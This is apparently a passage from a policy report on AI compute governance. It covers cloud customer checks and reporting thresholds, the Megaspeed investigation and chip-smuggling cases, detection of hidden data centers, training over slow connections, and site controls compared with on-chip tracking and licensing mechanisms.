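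Suppose a law requires a license for using more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which providers count as 281,000 H100-hours. A buyer without a license needs 600,000 hours, which cost about $1.56 million at $2.60 an hour. It sets up five companies, which rent 1,000 H100s one after another, each for five days.

| How the buyer rents | Hours per account | Largest total anyone sees, as a share of the threshold | Result |
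|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 600,000 | 214% | Warning, then refusal |
| Five accounts at one provider | 120,000 | 43% | No warning unless the provider links the accounts |
| Five providers with separate records | 120,000 | 43% | No warning |
| Five providers with pooled records | 120,000 | 214% | Warning during the second rental, refusal during the third |

This buyer can train a single model by using the five sites in turn, saving the model at the end of each rental and copying it to the next provider, so the slow connections between the sites hardly matter. Egan and Heim expect splitting to be inconvenient because developers prefer one large, closely connected cluster, but that inconvenience would affect a buyer who used all five sites at once.

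The threshold works only if somebody adds up each customer's hours across providers. They must match customers by their ultimate owner, since the five companies have different names. Each provider must also report customers far below the threshold, because a buyer that split its work among 20 providers might use only 14,050 chip-hours at each. A university renting 64 H100s would use that many in about nine days, so the reporting would bring many ordinary customers into a scheme that Egan and Heim meant for a few large ones. Providers could limit the intrusion by reporting small customers under a code and revealing their names only if the combined total crossed the threshold.

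US antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing this information. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance or legislation, and note that US authorities have accepted well-designed sharing of cyber threat information. They also suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. The companies would still have to combine the hours, and the technique would miss a buyer that named a different false owner to each company. A government agency could instead collect the totals, so that no provider saw a rival's sales.

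Banks have faced the same problem. When US law required them to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers broke up their deposits to stay below that amount. Splitting transactions to avoid a report is now a crime in itself. An international body also sets standards for banks and names countries with weak checks. Computing would need a similar body, because the buyer in the example could otherwise escape by taking most of its business to providers outside the scheme.

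### When the customer is a reseller

Several companies can stand between a chip and its user. One may own the building, another may own the servers, and a third may rent the servers and sell access to them by the hour. Each normally knows only the next company in the chain.

BIS now counts indirect access toward its remote-access threshold, so a provider also needs to know who its resellers' customers are. It could require resellers to report their customers' identities and how many hours each one uses, and refuse to serve resellers that won't. But a small reseller may be competing with the provider for customers and would be reluctant to hand over its customer list. An independent auditor could check the list without showing it to the provider.

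The United States does not yet have the system of auditors this would require. Avellar and Grunewald classify audits of how much computing a provider supplies to each customer as novel, meaning export authorities do not currently use them, and rate them as moderately effective. BIS has no program for accrediting outside auditors, though Avellar and Grunewald think such a program could make up for its shortage of staff.

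### What is known about Megaspeed?

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the most prominent test of whether a supplier can know who its customer's customers are. Drawing on a New York Times investigation, Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that Megaspeed emerged in 2023 from an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. Megaspeed spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips. Associated Press (2026) reports that it provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia.

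US authorities suspect that some of the chips went to China itself. In September 2024, American officials visited a Megaspeed subsidiary's data center in Malaysia and found some chips still in their boxes, which raised suspicion but was not conclusive, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*. Nvidia replied that it had found no evidence of smuggling and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Megaspeed says it complies with the law.

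The US government has confirmed the main steps of its investigation of Megaspeed, listed in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The Commerce Department began the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, the department inspected Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities, and Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the November 2026 statement on the case announced no charges against Megaspeed or its former chief executive.

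Even the no-sell listing is in dispute. The New York Times reported that the Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

The public evidence shows that Megaspeed made large purchases and came under serious investigation, but not that it smuggled chips. The case still illustrates a weakness in customer checks. Nvidia could examine Megaspeed's shareholders, but it could not learn from them who was logging in to Megaspeed's machines. Only Megaspeed could know that directly, and it earned money from those users. Approving a provider therefore helps only if the authority can also inspect the provider's customer records.

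### Chinese customers in Southeast Asia

Much of the reported Chinese use of chips in Southeast Asia may not have involved deception. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that by the mid-2020s, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers. According to MeriTalk, Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. In such cases the provider may have known who its customer was and had no clear duty to refuse.

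A supplier's own rules may be too lax to fill this gap. In November 2026, Nvidia told data center operators that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. If that share is measured in chips, a site with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese customers, more than six times the number that triggers the new US license requirement.

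### What the smuggling cases add

By November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. These cases show how people allegedly deceive sellers who rely on documents. They mainly concern physical shipments, however, so they do not show how well cloud providers check their customers.

Prosecutors charged the owner of a California computer company with sending more than $300 million of hardware to China while naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore. A packing list showed 27 servers with H100s going to Kuala Lumpur, but according to the indictment, an alleged accomplice wrote in an email that all 27 went on to China (Los Angeles Times, *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026).

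Payments can reveal the real buyer. In a 2025 case against people linked to ALX Solutions, another Californian company, prosecutors said the money came from companies in China and Hong Kong, not from the customers named on the shipments. PC Gamer's *Alleged 3-person smuggling operation accused of shifting tens of millions of dollars’* reports one payment of $1 million. A cloud provider could likewise check whether its customer is the one paying the bill.

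Site visits can also be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. They allegedly set up non-working copies of servers, with serial-number stickers, in place of machines already shipped to China. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An authority that vets a provider should therefore switch on some of the machines and compare their output with the bills.

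### Customer confidentiality

Cloud contracts usually prohibit providers from examining customers' work, and some services make it technically impossible. In confidential computing, the hardware keeps data encrypted or isolated while the chip is using it, so even the provider's administrators can't read it. A hospital could use this to rent chips without exposing patient records to the provider's staff, but a developer could also use it to hide prohibited training.

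A provider can still check identity, payment and chip-hours when a customer's work is encrypted, so a limit on total computing could still work. Encryption would mainly weaken rules about purpose, such as one that allowed medical models but not military ones. Egan and Heim hope that customers will eventually be able to prove what they trained without revealing their code or data. Until then, an authority could require customers above a threshold to let an approved inspector examine their work, and let smaller customers keep theirs encrypted.

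*Governing Through the Cloud* defends closer checks because they would mainly affect a few large companies, whose business data has less legal protection than personal data. That argument is reasonable for a company training a frontier model, but less convincing for a hospital whose computing jobs contain patient records, or for the many small customers whose hours providers would have to pool. For these customers, the law should limit reports to identity and hours, and say how long the authority may keep the reports.

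### Cost and liability

Providers who object to checking customers can point to the cost of similar checks in banking. Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. They reply that far fewer companies sell or buy computing on the scale they have in mind, and that providers already investigate large customers to make sure they can pay. That reply depends on a high threshold. Renting 758 H100s, the current US threshold, costs about $1.4 million a month, so more customers could reach it. A provider may have to investigate the ownership of many unrestricted customers to identify the restricted ones.

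Strict providers may also lose business to lenient ones. Egan and Heim concede that the United States could drive customers abroad if it acted alone. The November rule reduces this risk by covering American chips in foreign data centers, but a customer could still turn to a provider that uses Chinese chips.

The objection to holding providers liable is that a provider could check carefully and still be fooled by a well-made front company. The "knowledge" test in US export law gives honest providers some protection, but they can't be sure how much checking is enough. BIS has added to the uncertainty because it now maintains that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, although National Law Review notes that the earlier rule did not expressly mention rentals.

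A law could protect providers that complete a defined set of checks, keep records and report warning signs, and penalize those that ignore these duties. Regulators would have to enforce the penalties. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, but customers also became more evasive.

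## How many chips could stay outside approved sites unnoticed?

Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate that about a million AI chips, or 5 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, might still have no known owner after a thorough search of records. They also conclude that outsiders could find most data centers with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, unless someone was deliberately hiding them, and that sites below that size quickly become harder to find as they get smaller. The MIRI draft's threshold is far lower, at 16 H100-equivalents, and smaller groups of chips could lawfully stay outside approved sites.

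### What a search can find at each size

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and its cooling equipment helps distinguish it from a warehouse in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and may cover just 2,000 square meters. It usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual.

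Sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents more often use air-cooled chillers, long boxes also found on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-meter container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43 percent of US commercial buildings.

Electricity records also become less useful as data centers get smaller. Data centers use power at a steady rate day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But at 10 megawatts, their power use resembles that of factories and cryptocurrency mines, and US officials have identified 137 such mines. At 100 kilowatts, it resembles that of millions of ordinary American businesses.

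The table's last column gives Scher and colleagues' ratings of how well sales records and interviews would help a government search its own country. The other columns are based on Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Seen from above | In electricity records | Sales records and interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large buildings and cooling equipment | A very large, steady load | Both very useful |
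| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment usually stands out | Visible, but similar to some industry | Both very useful |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Similar to a hospital or hotel | Similar to a cold-storage warehouse | Both very useful |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive feature | Similar to millions of businesses | Interviews very useful, records less so |

Records and people therefore matter most for finding small sites, even though these sites leave fewer records and employ fewer people. Investigators could search beyond chip sellers, since Baker and colleagues point out that data centers contain many other specialized components whose suppliers keep records.

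Two other methods, monitoring network traffic and sensing vibration or noise, are of limited help in finding hidden chips. Outsiders cannot see the heavy traffic between chips that train a model together in one building, because it stays on the internal network. Vibration and noise sensors have to be near the suspected site, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

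These judgments assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think 100,000 would be hard to conceal.

### How firm is the 10-megawatt line?

The best direct evidence for the threshold is a data center classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It identified every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the four was a small university cluster.

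Four sites are too few to show that small data centers are invisible. A classifier that could find half of all small data centers would miss all four about 6 percent of the time (0.5<sup>4</sup> = 0.0625). Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of larger sites in the sample. They acknowledge that a single analysis cannot establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

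A national search might also do worse than the classifier. If a country had a million commercial buildings and a classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, inspectors would have 10,000 false alarms to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. It recommends them mainly for following construction at known sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual. A satellite launched in March 2026 can detect heat at a resolution of 3.5 meters, which might reveal warm buildings and equipment that ordinary images miss.

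Even large sites can lack the usual signs. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as each rack of chips draws more power.

A small team at Epoch AI has used public sources to catalog AI data centers. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the catalog covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent, replacing an earlier figure of 15 percent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, since the catalog concentrates on the United States and on sites opened since 2024. But the 96 listed sites have an average capacity of 157 megawatts for computing equipment, almost 16 times the 10-megawatt cutoff in the classifier test, so the catalog's coverage is weak evidence of how well a similar search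 would find sites near that cutoff.

### A million chips unaccounted for

The estimate of a million starts from the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch could not trace to a named company. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving "on the order of a million". They give no calculation for this figure.

The estimate is a guide to how many chips a search of records might miss. The number of hidden chips could be higher, because a known owner, especially a government, may keep chips at an undeclared site. It could also be lower, because some chips without a known owner may be in an ordinary company's server room.

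Koopmanschap and Barten also treat the million as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is very generous, because a secret site of that size would be extremely hard to overlook. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest data center by computing capacity in Epoch AI's catalog, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents and draws 946 megawatts.

Smaller groups of chips are the greater problem for the MIRI draft. A thousand H100s could reach its limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 12 days, so even if an authority found all but a thousandth of the unaccounted-for chips, the rest would still be enough for a prohibited training run.

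### What can sixteen lawful chips do?

The training times that Scher and colleagues give for a group of 16 H100s come from this calculation, which assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed:

- One H100: 1,979 trillion ÷ 2 = about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s
- Sixteen H100s: 1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s
- Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP: 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP: 63.2 million seconds, or 2 years

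The draft does not limit how many such groups a country may contain. If 100 of them worked together with no loss of efficiency, their 1,600 chips would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days. The chips would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices, which many companies and any government could afford.

The draft prohibits such pooling, even over slow connections. Its limit of 25 gigabits per second alone would not be enough, because researchers have trained models over much slower links.

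### How well does training work over slow connections?

A method called DiLoCo reduces how often chips have to exchange corrections. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine what their copies have learned. They exchange far less data, but the copies diverge between exchanges.

*DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a model with 107 billion parameters, the largest in the recent results, across separate clusters connected at only 1 gigabit per second, while hiding much of the communication delay. Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google (2026) developed a version of distributed training that tolerates failures at individual sites. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the team used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The method needed 236 times less bandwidth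 than ordinary training, and the model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data center.

The losses are much larger at speeds closer to those of a household connection. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested small models at 100 and 200 megabits per second. Each worker in the table is a machine with its own copy of the model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

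| Workers | Steps between exchanges | Time chips were busy at 100 Mbps | At 200 Mbps | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 36% | 53% | 18.65 |
| 8 | 500 | 74% | 85% | 22.67 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 85% | 92% | 28.17 |
| 16 | 100 | 21% | 34% | 19.99 |

Exchanging results less often kept the chips busy but produced a worse model. Doubling the number of workers left the chips idle for longer. A modified method that lets chips keep working during exchanges reduced idle time at 200 megabits per second, with almost no loss of model quality.

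If 100 groups of 16 H100s were busy only 21 percent of the time, they would need 35 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP instead of 7.3. If they lost nine-tenths of their speed, they would need 73 days, which is still ten times faster than one group working alone. Even very inefficient pooling could therefore defeat the purpose of the 16-chip threshold.

However, none of these experiments had 100 separate groups train a model to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Memory would be another obstacle. By common rules of thumb, a model that makes good use of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP has about 90 billion parameters, and training it takes about 1.4 terabytes of memory. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes, so the groups would need a smaller model or memory-saving techniques, which often slow training.

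Some of these obstacles may shrink. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a study of what these methods mean for AI governance, notes that DiLoCo can cope with participants who drop in and out. It also cites research by Charles and colleagues in which the method worked better as models grew. An authority should therefore not assume that large models will remain impractical to train this way. At present, it seems plausible that a well-organized company or government could pose a threat using 100 small groups, but much less plausible that hobbyists could.

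### Why the problem gets harder each year

Suppose an authority worries about models that 10,000 H100s can train today. If better methods kept cutting computing needs to a third each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the number of chips needed for an equally capable model in the same time would fall like this:

| Years from now | H100-equivalents needed | Approximate power | Appearance from above |
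|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment stands out |
| 1 | 3,300 | 3.3 MW | Below the size the classifier found |
| 2 | 1,100 | 1.1 MW | Similar to a hotel |
| 4 | 120 | 0.12 MW | About the size of a container |

In four years, a project that satellites could probably find would become too small for them to detect. The change might also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut computing needs by an estimated factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would reduce the 10,000 chips needed to about 1,400.

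If satellites can detect only sites that draw more than a fixed number of megawatts, each new generation of chips lets more computing fit below that threshold, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's figures for the Stargate site in Abilene imply about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A 10-megawatt site can therefore hold about 7,700 H100s, or newer chips equivalent to more than 12,000.

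A ban on research into better training methods could slow the first trend, and limits on chip production could slow the second. Without these measures, the authority would have to keep lowering its threshold while its tools for finding small sites became less useful.

### Consumer graphics cards

Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs, the kind sold for gaming, from their analysis, so their estimate of a million missing chips does not count them. They leave open whether these GPUs could be used to break an agreement.

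Gaming cards would count toward the MIRI draft's threshold. If each card were a fifth as fast as an H100, 81 of them together would form a covered cluster. But the draft's sales monitoring would not cover purchases as small as a few cards, so the buyer might never appear in the records.

Slow connections limit what scattered gaming cards can do, and each card has much less memory than an H100. But these cards matter more as training methods improve.

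### Can records and informants fill the gap?

Scher and colleagues want makers of chips and servers to hand over several years of sales records. They argue that even a secret government project probably bought its chips through traceable channels. They rate these records as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of every size down to 16 chips. This seems optimistic for the smallest clusters, because a record identifies the first buyer, who may have resold the chips since.

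Whistleblowers get the same rating for international inspections because they can tell foreign inspectors things that satellites can't detect. They are rated only somewhat useful for domestic searches. The drafters expect people to come forward because countries would sign such an agreement only if fear of AI were widespread. That is a reasonable hope in an open society, but less so where informants risk prison.

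Pooling small clusters would at least create more potential witnesses. Suppose each participating site had a 2 percent chance of exposure over the life of a project. One site would probably escape notice, but the chance that somebody exposed at least one of 100 sites would be:

1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup> = 0.87, or 87 percent

The calculation assumes that the sites are independent. If one company ran all 100 with a few trusted employees, the chance would be much lower.

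The ban on pooling would give police a reason to act on such a report. It would also help where nobody intended to break the rules, because a cloud company or university would not knowingly offer a prohibited service. But police would still have to find out who is pooling chips. Training between sites sends data over outside networks, where a network operator might notice large, regular transfers, but it is unclear whether the operator could distinguish them from ordinary backups. Scher and colleagues mention a stricter option, registering every chip and sale above one H100-equivalent. They left it out partly because they do not expect many loose chips to remain once authorities have cataloged the larger clusters.

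Waiting for hidden chips to wear out would work only if progress in training methods nearly stopped. AI chips typically have a useful life of just a few years, and if the authority tracked all new chips from the factory, it would need to find the old ones only once. But better training methods could outpace the loss of chips. If a fifth of the hidden chips failed each year while the computation needed to train a given model fell to a third, the remaining chips could do 2.4 times as much useful training as the year before (0.8 × 3).

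### Stopping only the largest projects

An authority mainly concerned with the largest training runs can set a higher limit and search for the sites that could exceed it, so it may not need to find every small cluster. The table shows how many H100s it would take to reach each proposed limit within a year, again assuming they run at half their peak 8-bit speed.

| Limit on total training | Proposals | H100s needed | Approximate power |
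|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | MIRI draft | 32 | 0.03 MW |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 320 | 0.3 MW |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | *A Narrow Path*; *Keep the Future Human* | 32,000 | 32 MW |

With a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, satellites and electricity records would help detect a violation at a single site. The 100 groups of 16 H100s would need 20 years to reach that limit even without losses, so the authority could largely ignore them. With either of the lower limits, a site could break the rules while looking like an ordinary small business from outside.

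The higher limit is easier to enforce but would permit models that MIRI considers too dangerous. It also might not stay easier to enforce for long. Several sites below 10 megawatts could together supply 32,000 chips if training over slow connections worked well. And if better methods kept cutting computing needs to a third each year, within two years about 3,600 H100s could train an equally capable model, and even a single site holding them all would be too small for the classifier to find.

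## How well do site controls replace controls built into the chip?

Site controls can already do much of what designers hope to build into chips, as long as owners declare their hardware and governments admit inspectors. They do little once owners or governments stop cooperating, which is when a secure chip would help most. No manufacturer appeared to sell such a chip in late 2026. Owners could install tracking software on existing chips but could also remove it.

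### Three designs and how ready they are

In 2024, Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that robust on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, so the first could have arrived in 2026. Scher and colleagues gave the same estimate in November 2025, which suggests that the mechanisms were no closer. Progress since then has been mostly in locating chips.

A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply, which limits how far away it can be. At the speed of signals in optical fiber, a reply that arrives after 0.8 milliseconds came from at most 80 kilometers (50 miles) away. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund advocating such checks, claims this accuracy. Export control mainly depends on which country a chip is in, and the check would usually reveal that a chip had left Malaysia for China. Confinement depends on which building the chip is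 in, and the check would not reveal that the hospital's servers were in a warehouse across town from the approved site.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund reports working prototypes of chip tracking on H100s, but the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the requirements, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation. A prototype can show that an honest owner's chip can respond to a tracking check, but engineers would still have to test whether a dishonest owner could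 fake the response.

Offline licensing, under which a chip must regularly get a new license to keep running, is further from use. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), H100s already have counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and traffic between chips. Designers would still have to add logic that enforces a limit, and protect that logic from the chip's owner. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs.

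The most ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. This "guarantee processor" checks every instruction and all data going in or out, so it could measure a training run's total computation without double-counting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites researchers who rate on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness" because they found no working prototypes. That rating seems too low for location checks, given the reported H100 prototypes, but fair for chips that measure and restrict their own work.

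### What Nvidia's software can do for existing chips

Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026, is the closest thing to a control that owners can add today. According to Nvidia (2026), the owner installs a small program on each server to send readings such as temperature, power draw and errors to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia publishes the program's code so that customers can check what it does.

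The service confirms a GPU's identity through attestation, in which the chip signs a message with a secret key that the manufacturer stored in it. Nvidia also compares the chip's firmware with a reference record to detect tampering. It offers these checks only for its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On H100s the software runs without attestation, according to Nvidia's setup guide, *RPM Installation*. For the hospital's 32 chips, Nvidia would therefore have to trust what the hospital's own servers reported.

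Nvidia's monitoring software estimates location from the GPU's readings and network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. It cannot switch a GPU off, and an administrator can remove it with one command. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, therefore doubted that it would do much against smuggling while operators could decline to use it.

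On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* explains that Nvidia wants to verify chips' identities and locations when BIS inspects these companies. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers after delivery. It has not said how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose.

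*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs at the time of the announcement. Even if each were three times as fast as an H100, they would make up only about 1 percent of the world's roughly 31 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. The new requirement should raise that share, but it doesn't cover American cloud companies, or hospitals and universities that run chips for themselves.

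Nvidia's main leverage is its control over new supply. It had reportedly already required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enroll before they could become official partners, which gives them preferred access to chips. An executive at an American hardware company with a Malaysian hub told Martin that the company would adopt the software if doing so helped its customers get approval for GPUs. A company that already has all the chips it wants would have much less reason to comply.

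### Would the Chip Security Act accept an inspected site instead?

The Chip Security Act would make the US Commerce Department require a way to verify whether advanced chips sent abroad had been diverted. Its supporters say that on-site audits would be accepted instead of tracking, and the text that a House committee approved in March 2026 supports that claim. The definition of a "chip security mechanism", quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), includes periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved location. Certifications by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips could also count. A data center with no outside network connection could therefore comply without sending any signals.

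The buyer might not get to choose, because the Commerce Department would decide which mechanisms to require. Audits could also be weak. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the text does not require surprise visits, so an owner might know when to hide things. The department could, but would not have to, keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. For chips outside the United States, such a record would closely resemble the register in the MIRI draft.

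The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott had just given the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Eastland's sources said that the chip bill and two related bills had undergone only minimal changes. Both chambers still had to pass the defense bill, as they have every year for half a century.

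Under the committee's deadlines, a law enacted in December 2026 would require basic mechanisms by December 2027. The department would then have until December 2028 to assess stronger ones and until the end of 2030 to make them compulsory, though it could move faster.

The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, sends it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country. It would apparently not cover chips that stay with the same owner in the same place, or chips in an American hospital. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes a clause that rules out reading the act as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside a set area. So the act could help authorities locate chips, but it would not limit clusters, show what anyone was computing or stop the work.

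### Fitting hardware to old chips

According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), location checks and offline licensing cannot be added to current chips unless the chips already have suitable firmware. This limits what a software update can achieve but does not rule out adding new hardware.

Scher and colleagues estimate that a retrofit would take one or two years, assuming authorities already track the chips. If someone had to develop a secure design first, the total would be three to seven years.

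Labor is probably a minor obstacle. At the end of 2025, the world had 20.2 million H100-equivalents, which would fill about 2.5 million eight-chip servers if every chip were an H100. If two technicians needed two hours for each server, the job would take 10 million working hours, or a year's work for about 6,300 people. The true number of servers is lower because many chips are faster than an H100.

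The design is the harder part, because engineers would have to adapt it to many kinds of server, and the United States and China would each have to trust hardware that the other might have tampered with. Technicians would also have to reach every chip, so the chips would probably have to be registered or consolidated before a retrofit.

### Comparing them function by function

The column on secure on-chip mechanisms assumes that engineers succeed in building them. Every verdict except the one on speed is about which control would work better once both were available.

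| Function | Control of the site | Secure on-chip mechanism | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a chip | To the rack, if the owner declared it | To about 50 miles, wherever it goes | Site for confinement, chip for smuggling |
| Limiting cluster size | Inspectors count chips and slow connections | Chips could refuse to join large groups | Chip |
| Seeing its use | Outside measurements and re-run jobs | A second processor counts the work | Chip |
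| Stopping it | Someone cuts the power | The license expires | Site for large clusters, chip for small ones |
| Uncooperative host government | Ends when inspectors must leave | Lasts until the state breaks the protection | Chip |
| Confidentiality | Visits and re-run jobs can expose secrets | A location reply reveals little | Chip |
| Running cost | Visits and often rack space | Servers, software and follow-up | Chip |
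| Speed of deployment | Months | Years | Site |

An inspector can trace a chip's location to a specific rack, which a timed reply from the chip cannot do. But if the chip is moved, the inspector may not find out until the next visit, whereas daily timed replies would reveal a long-distance move almost at once. Neither method finds an old chip that nobody registered.

**Cluster size** is easy to control inside an inspected building, because inspectors can count the chips and slow the connections between them. They have no such control over small groups of chips in different buildings that secretly work together. A guarantee processor could in principle block its chip from taking part, since it would have access to the data passing between chips. Old chips would weaken even this control. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* notes that newer training methods can combine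 different kinds of hardware, so an evader could add unregistered chips to registered ones. If registered chips did 30 percent of a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the authority would see only 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, well below the MIRI draft's limit.

Inspectors can only infer a chip's **use** from power draw, network traffic and samples of past work, with the gaps described earlier. A processor with access to every instruction would provide much better information, but even that might not show whether a model's answers were going to customers or into further training on other chips.

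**Stopping** a chip takes seconds once an inspector with the authority to cut its power is in the building. An offline license needs no visit, but the chip can keep running until the license expires. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s could complete 25 training runs at the MIRI draft's limit, while the hospital's 32 chips would complete about 8 percent of one. A monthly license would so suit the hospital, but a large site would need one that lasted less than a day or ran out after a set amount of computing.

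Site controls and built-in controls differ most under an **uncooperative host government**. A government that expels the inspectors keeps every working chip in the building, although other governments would at least know that something was wrong and where the chips were. Chips with built-in licensing would stop working once their licenses ran out, unless the government's engineers had broken the protection, which they could work on in their own laboratories for as long as they liked. Current chips would probably not withstand such an attack, so the advantage of built-in controls depends on a level of security that nobody has demonstrated.

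On **confidentiality**, a location check that gives only a chip's approximate position reveals far less than an inspection that re-runs jobs with patient records. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the exporter would keep the location data and notify the government only if it found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This arrangement would reassure many businesses, but a rival government would hardly accept it as proof of compliance with a treaty. Fleet Intelligence is more intrusive than a location check because it also collects data on how hard each GPU is working.

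The **running cost** of chip controls should be low once they exist. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require ten more full-time employees at BIS and cost the agency $12 million through 2031. At the $5,000 per visit assumed earlier, the same money would pay for quarterly inspections of 100 sites for six years. The estimate excludes companies' spending and the cost of developing secure hardware.

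The clearest advantage of site control is speed. Governments could start registering chips now. If they had storage for the chips that had to be switched off, they might empty the unapproved buildings they know about within the 120 days in the MIRI draft. By contrast, even the limited mechanisms in the Chip Security Act might not be compulsory until the end of 2027.

### Where the two work better together

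An on-chip mechanism does not have to withstand an attacker forever if inspectors regularly examine the chip. For example, if a skilled team needs six months to break the protection without leaving traces, quarterly inspections could interrupt the work. Without inspections, the chip would be unprotected after six months.

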